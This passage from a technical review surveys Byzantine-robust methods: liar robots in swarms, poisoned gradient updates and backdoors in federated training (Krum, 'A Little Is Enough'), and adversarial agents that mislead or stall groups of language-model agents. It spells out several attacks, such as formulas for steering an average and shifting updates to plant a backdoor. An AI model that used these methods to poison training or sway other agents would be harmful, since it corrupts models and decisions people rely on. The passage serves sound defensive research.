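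They ran three experiments, each starting with 12 robots and lasting an hour, with ten simulation runs per setting.

| Start | New arrivals | Ten-report probation | One-report probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest, 4 liars | Three per removal, each with a 50% chance of being a liar | Fewer honest robots removed; about a third of the swarm still liars when they stay 0.09 below the estimate | More honest robots removed; a similar share of liars left when they stay 0.09 below the estimate |
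| 12 honest | Liars only: two at set times and two per removal | Liars reach 80% of the swarm, then fall below 33% | Liars reach 100%; the error stays high |
| 12 honest | More at set times and two per removal, each with a 50% chance of being a liar | Almost no liars left when they stay 0.09 below the estimate; swarm nearly doubles | More liars left |

With the longer probation, the swarm generally removed at least as many liars as with the shorter one, and fewer honest robots. In the second experiment, the longer probation let the swarm recover even after liars had become a large majority, because most of them could not yet vote. With the shorter probation, liars began voting out honest robots almost immediately. Only founding members could add blocks to the ledger, so as they disappeared, the ledger could stall, preventing further removals.

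In the first experiment, liars that stayed 0.09 below the estimate were hard to remove but did limited harm. They still made up about a third of the swarm, yet the estimate remained within 5 percentage points of the truth. Whether an error of that size matters on a floor that is 25% white depends on what the swarm does with the estimate.

Many honest robots still lost their places, especially in the third experiment. One cause is the test for collusion, which treats close agreement as suspicious. If honest readings scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.10, about half of them fall within 0.07 of it, the margin the test uses. As the robots collect more sightings and their estimates improve, this share rises and the test becomes more likely to flag honest robots. It could also flag robots as colluding when they only share a sensor fault.

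The limit on entry matters as much as the vote. Zakir and colleagues admitted two or three newcomers for each robot removed, plus a few at set times, and they note that removals must keep pace with arrivals. The experimenters enforced this limit in the simulations, but a real swarm would need some way to detect when ten new identities belong to the same robot. Because entry is tied to removals, every honest robot the liars vote out also makes room for more newcomers, who may be liars too.

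The attackers were cleverer than in 2023, but they were designed for the old filter. None of them made ten honest reports to gain the vote and then started lying. Zakir and colleagues argue that a voting system can guard against this by using a robot's whole history, but the version they tested uses only recent rounds. All the honest robots used the same detection method, so the experiments don't show how much it would help to keep the method secret or vary it between robots.

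Tests with physical robots covered only the second experiment. Each of the four runs started with eight robots and used a different combination of liar and probation period. The number of robots in the swarm changed much as it did in matching simulations. The runs show that the system works on real machines, but four are too few to estimate how often it removes the wrong robot.

### Accusations instead of outlier tests

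The ledger evaluates a report by its distance from an estimate. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) instead propose that robots accuse others of specific misbehaviour they have observed. For example, if one robot claims to have seen a target somewhere and a second robot goes there and finds nothing, the second robot sends out a signed accusation, which the other robots pass on until every honest robot has received it.

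When one robot accuses another, a third robot cannot tell which of them is lying. But if honest robots never accuse each other, at least one of the two must be Byzantine. Each robot therefore looks for the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and ignores the observations of every robot in that set. With f Byzantine robots, the set can contain at most f accusations, so the method ignores at most f honest robots when it ignores all the Byzantine ones.

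In an example with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, robots 1 and 6 report false targets. Robot 3 can see the real target and accuses both. Robot 0 accuses robot 1, and robot 5 accuses robot 6, after each finds nothing at the place it was sent to. One way to form the most pairs of accuser and accused, without using any robot twice, is to pair 3 with 6 and 0 with 1. The swarm then ignores observations from all four, including honest robots 0 and 3, but still uses those from robots 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3 can still pass on messages and follow the target.

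The method catches every liar only if every group of liars has at least as many different honest accusers as it has members. One honest robot that accuses several liars is not enough, because it can be part of only one pair.

Unlike W-MSR, this method does not require anyone to guess the number of liars in advance. The network only has to stay connected after any F robots are removed, whereas the corresponding condition for W-MSR is connection after any 2F are removed. A single honest observer can also spread new information, which W-MSR with F = 1 prevented in the hallway example. Wardega and colleagues report that the method worked with hundreds of robots in tests on tracking targets, synchronising clocks and finding positions.

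In a swarm of 20 robots with seven liars, blocking all the liars would also block seven of the 13 honest robots. If σ = 0.10 and errors are independent, the mean of the remaining six readings has a standard deviation of 0.041, compared with 0.028 for all 13 honest readings. This loss of precision is small compared with the damage seven liars can do to a plain mean, but it grows with the number of liars.

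The method also depends on accusations being correct. A target that moves away before the second robot arrives could make an honest report look false. Lies are even harder to catch on the tile floor, because two honest robots that cross different tiles can get quite different readings. A robot could soundly accuse another only if it had checked the same tiles or watched the other's route. Accusations therefore work better for claims that another robot can check on the spot than for estimates built up over a long route.

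Forged identities would defeat this method too, since an attacker could use each new identity to accuse another honest robot. Wardega and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a trusted authority gives every robot its identity before deployment and that no robots join later. The authority does not have to be present during the task.

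## False updates in the joint training of a model

A robot can check another robot's claim by going to the place it describes. Computers that train a model together usually cannot check each other's updates this way, because each works on data that the others cannot see.

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. In distributed training, a server sends the current parameters to many participants. Each participant uses its share of the data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The server averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and starts the next round. In federated training, each participant's private data stay on its device, and the participant often takes several steps before it sends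 the total change in the parameters. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) mentions Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri as products that use federated training.

### One participant can set the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single Byzantine participant defeats any rule that adds up the reports with fixed weights. Let V₁ to Vₙ be the reported gradients and let the server compute

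F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where no weight is zero. Suppose that participant n wants the result to be U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ,

and substituting this into the sum gives F = U. A robot that knows the other readings can choose its swarm's mean in the same way, and different weights only change the number it has to send. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server would have to know which participant to silence.

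An attacker must know the other reports to make the average equal exactly U. Without that knowledge, the attacker can still ruin the average by sending a very large gradient.

### Krum

One alternative is to choose the single report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one attacker but fails against two. One attacker sends an extreme report that moves the average of all reports far away, and the second submits that average as its own report. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks it.

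Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring distant reports. For n participants, of whom up to f may be Byzantine, the server takes these steps:

1. For each report, it finds the n − f − 2 other reports closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the report's score.
3. It uses the report with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Suppose that five honest participants report 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6, and two attackers both report −5. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score covers a report's three nearest neighbours. The report of 0.9 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21, and it is close to the honest mean of 1.02. The two false reports are identical, but the next two neighbours of each are honest reports far away, so each has a score of about 65.

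Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. This guarantees that a false report has at least two honest reports among its neighbours, so Krum can select it only if it is fairly close to honest ones.

The proof that Krum's choice points in roughly the right direction also requires the honest reports to be precise. With 51 participants and f = 12, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than 23 times as long as the typical noise in an honest report. Participants can reduce this noise by using more data for each gradient, but the noise falls only with the square root of the amount of data. If the noise is initially as long as the gradient, each participant needs about 550 times as much data per round to meet the requirement.

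### The wrong direction at a small distance

An aggregate can be close to the honest mean and still make the model worse. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, give an example with one parameter. Three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. In order, the reports are

−4, −2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3,

so the median is −0.1. It is an honest value and only 0.2 from the honest mean, whereas the mean of all five reports is −1.14. But it has the wrong sign, so the server moves the parameter in the direction that raises the loss.

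With many parameters, the equivalent test uses the inner product, which is found by multiplying each number in the aggregate by the corresponding number in the true gradient and adding the results. If the sum is negative, a small enough step raises the loss. Xie and colleagues call attacks that aim for a negative sum "inner product manipulation."

The median becomes more vulnerable as training succeeds. The true gradient approaches zero near the best parameters, but honest reports still vary because each participant computes its gradient from a different sample of data. Xie and colleagues prove that when attackers are one short of a majority, they can reverse the median once every number in the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest participants and σ is the standard deviation of their reports. With 12 attackers among 25 participants, this threshold is 0.29σ.

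Krum requires a different attack, in which all the attackers send the same small multiple of the honest mean with its sign reversed. Their reports are identical, so each has many neighbours at distance zero, while honest reports in a high-dimensional space lie far apart. A false report can therefore get the lowest score. Xie and colleagues' proofs cover a severe case, in which attackers make up almost as large a share as each rule permits.

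### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that a smaller share of attackers could do serious damage without sending any unusual number. The attackers first compute honest updates from their own data. For each parameter, they use these updates to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of everyone's reports, and then they all send

μ + zσ.

The attackers place their false value z standard deviations from the mean, choosing z so that a few honest reports are probably even further out. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, two honest reports beyond the false value are enough to make it the median. About 4% of a bell curve is more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is two participants in 50, so z can be 1.75.

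Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 participants on two image tasks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On CIFAR10, 20% of participants were attackers, who shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy, which is the baseline for the falls below.

| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
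|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of reports, then trims that set parameter by parameter. The plain average did best because it diluted the false reports with all the honest ones. It is still unsafe, because one attacker can defeat it by sending a huge gradient. Baruch and colleagues point out that a group could assign one member to do this while the rest attack the filters.

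The same method can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern the attacker chooses. With 12 attackers and a shift limited to 0.2σ, the CIFAR10 model put more than 80% of images with a bright square in one corner into the attackers' chosen class under all three filters, compared with 7% under plain averaging. On MNIST, however, a larger shift made the backdoor work every time under plain averaging.

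These results disproved the belief that harmful updates must look extreme. They are less informative about today's defences, because Baruch and colleagues used small networks and rules that examined each round separately.

### Many numbers and many rounds

A rough calculation shows why Krum did so badly. Suppose honest reports have independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters. The squared distance between two honest reports is then about 2dσ². If the false reports are identical and shifted by σ in every parameter, the squared distance from each of them to an honest report is also about 2dσ², but the distance between them is zero. With ten attackers among 51 participants, a report's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest report scores about 78dσ², while a false one scores only about 60dσ², because nine of its neighbours add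 nothing to the sum.

Even three attackers would win, with a score of 88dσ² against 92dσ² for the honest reports. This fits Baruch and colleagues' finding that 5% of attackers cut Krum's accuracy by a third. However, Krum also chose false reports on MNIST with a shift of 1.5σ, where by this calculation it should choose honest ones, so real noise must be less regular than the calculation assumes.

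The CIFAR10 model had about a million parameters. As in the earlier example of long reports, small coordinated shifts can therefore add up to a large one without making any single report look unusual.

The shifts also repeat from round to round. If 20% of participants shift their reports by σ, the plain average moves by 0.2σ per round, while noise in the honest reports moves it by about 0.13σ. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 20σ but the noise to only 1.3σ, because independent errors partly cancel. As the model drifts, the honest gradients oppose the shift, and training settles where they cancel it. For example, a single parameter x with loss x²/2 has gradient x, so if the aggregate is always 0.2 too high, training stops at −0.2 instead of the correct value, 0.

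More rounds cannot remove such an error. In *Distributed Learning with Adversarial Gradient Perturbations*, Sangsiri and Tao (2026) study a server whose every reply may be wrong by up to h. They assume that the loss function has a single valley and that the best parameters lie within a distance R of the starting point. They prove that no method can guarantee a loss within hR/2 of the minimum, even with unlimited queries, but that a suitable method always gets within 5hR.

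Sangsiri and Tao's proof uses two loss functions that slope in opposite directions. If neither slope exceeds h, a reply of zero is allowed for both, so the server cannot determine which direction lowers the loss. They had in mind participants who blur their gradients for privacy, but the same problem arises if a filter guarantees only that each aggregate is within h of the true gradient.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) calls an aggregation rule strong if its worst-case error is close to the theoretical minimum, and weak otherwise. It reports that new attacks have circumvented weak rules, while practical versions of strong ones have stopped many older attacks. The strong rules' success is encouraging but not conclusive, since those older attacks did not adapt to them.

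### When honest participants differ

Krum's proof assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source, which they usually don't in federated training. A hospital that treats mostly children will send different updates from one that treats mostly older people, even if each collects more records from its own patients.

An unusual update poses the same problem as the lone high reading among 100 radiation sensors. The update may be honest or false, so the server risks an error whether it keeps or discards it.

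Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, state the general limit. Let G² be the largest allowed average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their mean. With f attackers among n participants, no method can guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of

(f/n)G².

A perfect result would be zero. This is the adversarial error floor again, but with differences in data instead of random noise. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) likewise describes an error bound that depends on the share of attackers and the differences between honest participants. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs an example with two honest participants in which a rule that meets a standard definition of robustness still leads the server to minimise the wrong function.

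Rules that filter out false updates can lower a model's accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules without attackers on CIFAR10, with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging and a trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, presumably because it keeps one participant's update per round and discards the others.

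### Mixing and memory

Allouah and colleagues reduce the differences between reports before filtering them. In their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including the report itself. It then passes the mixed reports to Krum, a median or another rule.

In the earlier example with two false reports of −5, the five reports nearest to any honest one are the five honest ones, so mixing turns every honest report into their mean, 1.02. Each false report becomes −1.52, and the median of the seven mixed reports is 1.02. False reports closer to the honest ones can still enter some of these averages, so mixing doesn't remove their influence completely. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing brings several standard rules to the best possible order of error, (f/n)G².

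They tested this on MNIST with 17 participants whose data differed greatly, four of them attackers. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, including versions of the two from 2019. Without attackers, the model reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Median of each parameter | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean of each parameter | 27% | 79% |
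| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all reports. Mixing did not help it against every attack, and under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* its accuracy fell from 92% to 81%. The figures also somewhat overstate the accuracy a server could expect, because they give the best accuracy at any point in training. A server would need reliable test data of its own to stop at that point.

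All the rules in the table also used memory across rounds. Each honest participant sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ,

where gₜ is the latest gradient and β was 0.9. If the noise is independent between rounds and the true gradient changes slowly, this cuts the noise in honest reports to about 23% of its former size. Attackers who want to stay within the honest spread must then make their shifts smaller too. Momentum does not shrink lasting differences in data, and in Allouah and colleagues' analysis the error from G² remains however long training lasts.

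Researchers have continued to develop both attacks and defences. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing attacks and defences, offers nearest-neighbour mixing and three other ways to treat updates before filtering them. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) presents an attack that keeps false updates consistent between rounds. Its tests use one fake participant for every five genuine ones, which leaves open how often attackers could obtain such a share.

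### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume attackers control a large share of the devices in a large federated system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Even at $25 per device, this would cost $6.25 billion, and someone able to take over so many phones could make more money by stealing passwords. They consider 0.01% of devices a realistic upper limit for attackers who can send any update they like, and 0.1% for those who can only corrupt the data on a device.

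By the earlier formula for the median, false updates from 24% of participants can shift a parameter by 0.41σ, but those from 0.1% can shift it by only about 0.001σ.

Experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues support part of the argument. When 0.1% of participants corrupted their data, plain averaging lost at most two percentage points of accuracy on three tasks. When only 0.01% sent arbitrary updates, however, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on a handwriting task and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Shejwalkar and colleagues still call plain averaging highly robust, but they write that a loss of three to seven points would matter to a commercial service.

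Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of participants compromised, attacks usually lower the model's accuracy by less than one point when a robust rule combines the updates. One such rule, norm bounding, simply shrinks any update longer than a set limit before averaging, so an attacker who controls few participants can no longer compensate by sending a huge update.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, add that servers choose participants at random each round. If a server picks ten of 100, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four of the ten in 99% of rounds. If the attacker controls only five, 58% of rounds include none of them, 34% include one and 8% include more. But even one of them supplies a tenth of that round's updates, and that can be enough to make plain averaging fail.

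Chen and colleagues limited attackers to between 1% and 10% of participants, gave devices different data and unreliable connections, and did not let attackers enlarge their updates. Under these conditions, backdoor attacks that had looked uniformly strong became unstable, and some worked only when they visibly damaged the model's normal performance. Others remained effective on photographs, film reviews and news articles. The results cover only backdoors, so they don't show how much a realistic attacker could lower overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated-training platforms, and only three listed a robust rule such as Krum, so most operators would depend on attackers being rare.

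The objection that attackers know too much is weaker than the one about numbers. Blanchard and colleagues assume that attackers can see every report, which is useful for a proof but would be hard to achieve in practice. The attack by Baruch and colleagues needs only the attackers' own data, and *XFED* (2026) presents an attack whose participants do not collude.

The argument about numbers also depends on who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks Sybil attacks. Without that protection, the cost of buying phones would no longer limit an attacker. In a group of five hospitals, one compromised member makes up 20% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks on such groups unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That may be true, but it does not show that the averaging rule could withstand a false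 update from a member.

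## Language-model agents that receive false messages

In joint training, a false update changes the average but not what the honest participants send in that round. Language-model agents read each other's messages, so a false message can also change the honest agents' answers. It then affects the vote both directly and through every agent it persuades.

In a simple vote, each agent answers alone and the group takes the most common answer. In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and reasons, answer again and then vote. Some groups instead exchange messages until enough members declare that they agree.

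Condorcet's theorem requires independent votes, which copies of one model rarely cast even when they answer alone. Reading each other's answers makes their votes even less independent. After a debate, four matching votes out of five may come from four agents that reached the same answer separately, or from one agent that persuaded three others.

### What discussion adds to a vote

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how much of the change in agents' answers during a debate comes from the other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again separately under three conditions: with only an instruction to reconsider, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

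When copies reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, they changed 37% of their own. Of the copies that kept their answer, 29% switched to another copy's answer when they saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The majority answer was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions at first. It was right on 77.35% both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning, although the exchange used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a similar result from Choi and colleagues, who found that debate was no more accurate than independent answering when both used the same method to combine answers.

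Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 6% of the time when no peer was right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. An agent that mostly follows the majority, like a robot that polls several neighbours, resists a single liar but repeats a mistake that most of its peers share.

An agent that gives in to a majority may not have changed its own assessment of the question. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority. In all four models tested, some of these agents still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Agreement after a debate can therefore overstate how far the agents' own reasoning supports the answer.

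### Groups that fail to agree

An attacker can make a group settle on a false answer or stop it from settling on any. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested agreement with a number task. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and the honest agents must all agree on one of their starting numbers. No number is better than another. In each round, every agent sends a number and a short justification to all the others, then votes on whether to stop. The run ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or fails after 50 rounds.

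If every agent is honest, a short program can solve this in one round by making each agent adopt the lowest number it sees. The language models did much worse, reaching valid agreement in only 41.6% of the 600 trials that Berdoz and colleagues ran without adversaries. The trials used groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents based on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open models. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Merely telling the larger model that adversaries might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

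Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each setup 25 times. They report that even one adversary made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely stopped with an invalid result.

The stopping rule explains part of this. With three or four adversaries that never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must vote to stop, and a single hesitant one can cause a timeout. But with one adversary, six honest votes are enough, so the adversary's messages probably kept the honest agents from settling on a number.

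These results do not show that the groups would resist being steered. The adversaries were told to prevent agreement, and a timeout counted as a win for them, so they had no reason to promote a particular number. If the group followed the rule of adopting the lowest number, it would always agree, because everyone sees the same proposals. But one adversary could make it agree on 0 by proposing it.

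### Letting the receiver judge an answer

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted W-MSR, which drops extreme neighbouring values before averaging, to answers written in words. Such answers have no natural order from low to high, so each agent ranks them by how likely it thinks they are to be correct:

1. The agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
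2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives from them.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It writes a new answer using the remaining ones and their scores, then repeats the exchange.

Suppose F = 2 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. It drops the last two and keeps the answer that scored 0.6, although it considers that answer worse than its own.

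An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on the confidence each sender reported, so a liar could claim a confidence of 1. When the receiver does the scoring, the liar has to write something the receiver judges correct.

Because the new method drops only low-scoring answers, Lee and colleagues require an (F + 1)-robust network instead of the (2F + 1)-robust one that W-MSR needs. With seven agents and F = 3, the network must be 4-robust, which is the highest robustness seven agents can have. This condition ensures that information from at least one agent can still reach all the others after filtering, and that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The scores can still be wrong, so the final answer may be wrong too.

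Most tests used four agents based on a stronger model, two based on a weaker one, and one adversary. The test in the last row of the table used four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. The figures show how often the majority of honest agents was right after the exchange, with ranges across different networks.

| Stronger model and test | Sender reports confidence | Receiver scores answers |
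|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 maths problems | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| Qwen3-4B, 500 maths problems | 47–50% | 73–75% |
| GPT-5, 30 common-sense questions | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, contest maths | 10% | 93% |

The gaps are large mainly because the older method did so badly. Before any exchange, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had answered every contest problem correctly. They were a majority of the seven agents, so a simple vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, compared with 93% after filtering.

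Exchange was more useful when agents had something to learn from each other. On the 500 maths problems, the weaker agents improved from 42–44% to 55–60%, and the stronger ones from about 68% to 71–72%. But with seven agents, exchange takes 91 model calls per question over the six rounds used in the tests, compared with seven for a vote.

The attack was fairly easy to detect. The adversaries sent answers to unrelated questions while claiming full confidence, so a receiver that checked an answer against the question had a good chance of rejecting it. A plausible wrong argument would be harder to detect. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent could give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer.

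### Combining evaluators' scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer without communicating with each other. Evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' lists of scores with a geometric median. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

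A false answer therefore cannot influence the other workers, although every evaluator still reads it. Jo and Park tested the system on one question with ten answers, one of them false, and eight honest evaluators based on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. They added false evaluators that gave the false answer full marks and the others zero. A correct answer won with up to six false evaluators, but the false answer won with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

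An honest majority limits how far false scores can move a geometric median, but even a limited shift can change which answer ranks first. The false evaluators submitted identical lists, so they all moved the median in the same direction, while differences among the honest lists partly offset each other. Taking the plain median of each answer's total scores would probably have withstood this attack. With seven false evaluators, that median is the lowest honest score for each honest worker's answer and the highest honest score for the false answer. In the published scores, the two best answers, both correct, would get 66 out of 100, and the false answer would get 39.

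The honest evaluators also made mistakes that taking the median could not remove. With one false evaluator present, the combined score was 83.0 for one honest worker's wrong answer but only 55.6 for another's correct answer. The deliberately false answer was easier to spot because Jo and Park had created it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers.

On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two systems that vote on a leader's proposal. They assumed which answer the leader would propose instead of running those systems, so the comparison is weak evidence that DecentLLMs is more accurate.

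### One falsehood that turns several votes

A limit on the number of attackers is useful only if it also limits the number of wrong votes. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, consider a group that accepts a proposal when q members approve it. If f members are attackers and up to e honest members wrongly approve the same bad proposal, the group is safe only if

q > f + e.

Suppose two of seven agents are attackers and a proposal needs five approvals. The usual rule requires at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f attackers, so seven can tolerate two. But a bad proposal still passes if both attackers and at least three of the five honest agents approve it. If each honest agent has a 0.1 probability of approving it by mistake, the proposal passes 0.9% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 10% of the time when the five are copies that always make the same mistake.

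Requiring six approvals would prevent three mistaken agents from passing a bad proposal. But the two attackers could then block every good proposal by withholding their votes, similar to how the adversaries in the number task caused timeouts.

He and Yu prove that adding copies cannot reduce the risk below the probability that they all fail together, as long as the copies alone can supply enough approvals. *SoK* (2026) gives a related limit for partial correlation. If each committee member errs with probability e and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the majority can err with probability at least ρe, however large the committee is. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), from the same research programme as He and Yu's paper, recommends assuming that validators from one model family may be strongly correlated unless measurements justify assuming a lower correlation.

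An attacker can also make a rare shared failure common. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine votes that are independent except when a shared failure raises every agent's error rate. Suppose, for example, that each agent errs with probability 0.1 on most questions but 0.8 on the one question in ten where the shared failure occurs. A majority of nine is then wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 1% if the agents erred independently at the same average rate.

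If an attacker replaces one of the nine agents and sends a message that triggers the shared failure on every question, the majority is wrong 99% of the time. The damage comes from the votes the message changes, since eight agents that never erred would easily outvote the attacker.

Hao and colleagues measured how easily one false message changes an agent's answer. They selected 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of abandoning correct answers. In each case, they assigned the agent a correct earlier answer and showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. They then gave the same material to two other models.

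| Message from the false peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Wrong answer with a plausible argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

These percentages show how often each model adopted the wrong answer. They would probably be lower in ordinary debates, because the cases were chosen for susceptibility. Still, the same false arguments misled models from three developers.

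The experiment tested one agent at a time, so it doesn't show how often several copies accept the same falsehood. They probably often would, because Li and Hai found near-perfect correlation between repeated judgments by one model, and copies that receive the same message have one more input in common. This inference is less secure if the copies have different instructions, earlier answers or sources.

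*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) tested attacks on groups of two to 101 agents. In the same study, ten people judged 48 adversarial replies. They agreed with almost none of the replies about whether a text was harmful, and with nearly 30% of those about whether two questions meant the same thing. Replies that people find unconvincing can still mislead agents, so human reviewers may underestimate how dangerous a message is.

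*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses adversarial peers that argue for a fixed wrong answer in different rhetorical styles. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), an insider tries either to lead the others to a wrong option or to split them. These designs test persuasion more directly than the number task does, because the questions have correct answers and the attackers promote wrong ones.

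*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a council of three agents in which two adversaries proposed the same wrong answer and one honest agent proposed the right one. After one round, the honest agent switched to the wrong answer. The adversaries already had a majority, but the switch removed the only dissenting answer. A separate model that read the arguments and wrote the final answer also chose the wrong option. In other cases, the honest agent kept proposing the right answer and gave new reasons for it. Hao and colleagues' control condition showed that some switches happen because the question is difficult, not because the agent was persuaded.

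### Whether stronger models resist

Stronger models would probably do better on the number task, since Qwen3-14B succeeded about four times as often as Qwen3-8B. But two small models from one family are a poor basis for estimating how well current leading models would do. The task also has no correct number for an agent to work out, so it does not test whether a capable agent can recognise a false claim.

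Using a stronger model cannot make up for a rule that gives liars too much influence. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 100% alone but 10% under the method that relied on senders' confidence. They kept most of their accuracy when receivers did the scoring, although the off-topic answers did not test whether the agents could resist a clever argument.

Hao and colleagues chose the cases for their single-peer experiment using GPT-4o's failures, so differences between models in that experiment are hard to interpret. A fairer comparison used 14,055 cases in which an agent with a correct answer faced a three-to-one majority for a wrong one. In these cases, Qwen3-Plus abandoned the correct answer only two percentage points less often than GPT-4o.

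An agent's set-up can affect how often it yields to a majority more than the choice of model does. In Ni's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B switched to the majority's answer on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when that answer was hidden. This result comes from one small model, but keeping an agent's first answer in view is an easy precaution to test on larger ones.

Telling agents to think independently is less promising as a general defence. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to copy a peer. It reduced both harmful and helpful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy. This happened because the method used to select the agents could predict which ones would switch, but not whether the switch would be a mistake.

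Telling good switches from bad ones requires evidence about the answer itself. He and Yu prove that counting approvals cannot guarantee that an accepted proposal is valid, because a valid proposal and an invalid one could receive the same votes. A group also needs a reliable check, such as a test that runs the proposed code, or a measured limit on how many honest members wrongly approve the same proposal. That limit must also hold for proposals an attacker selects, because the average error rate on ordinary tasks can be low even if most members fail on a few of them.
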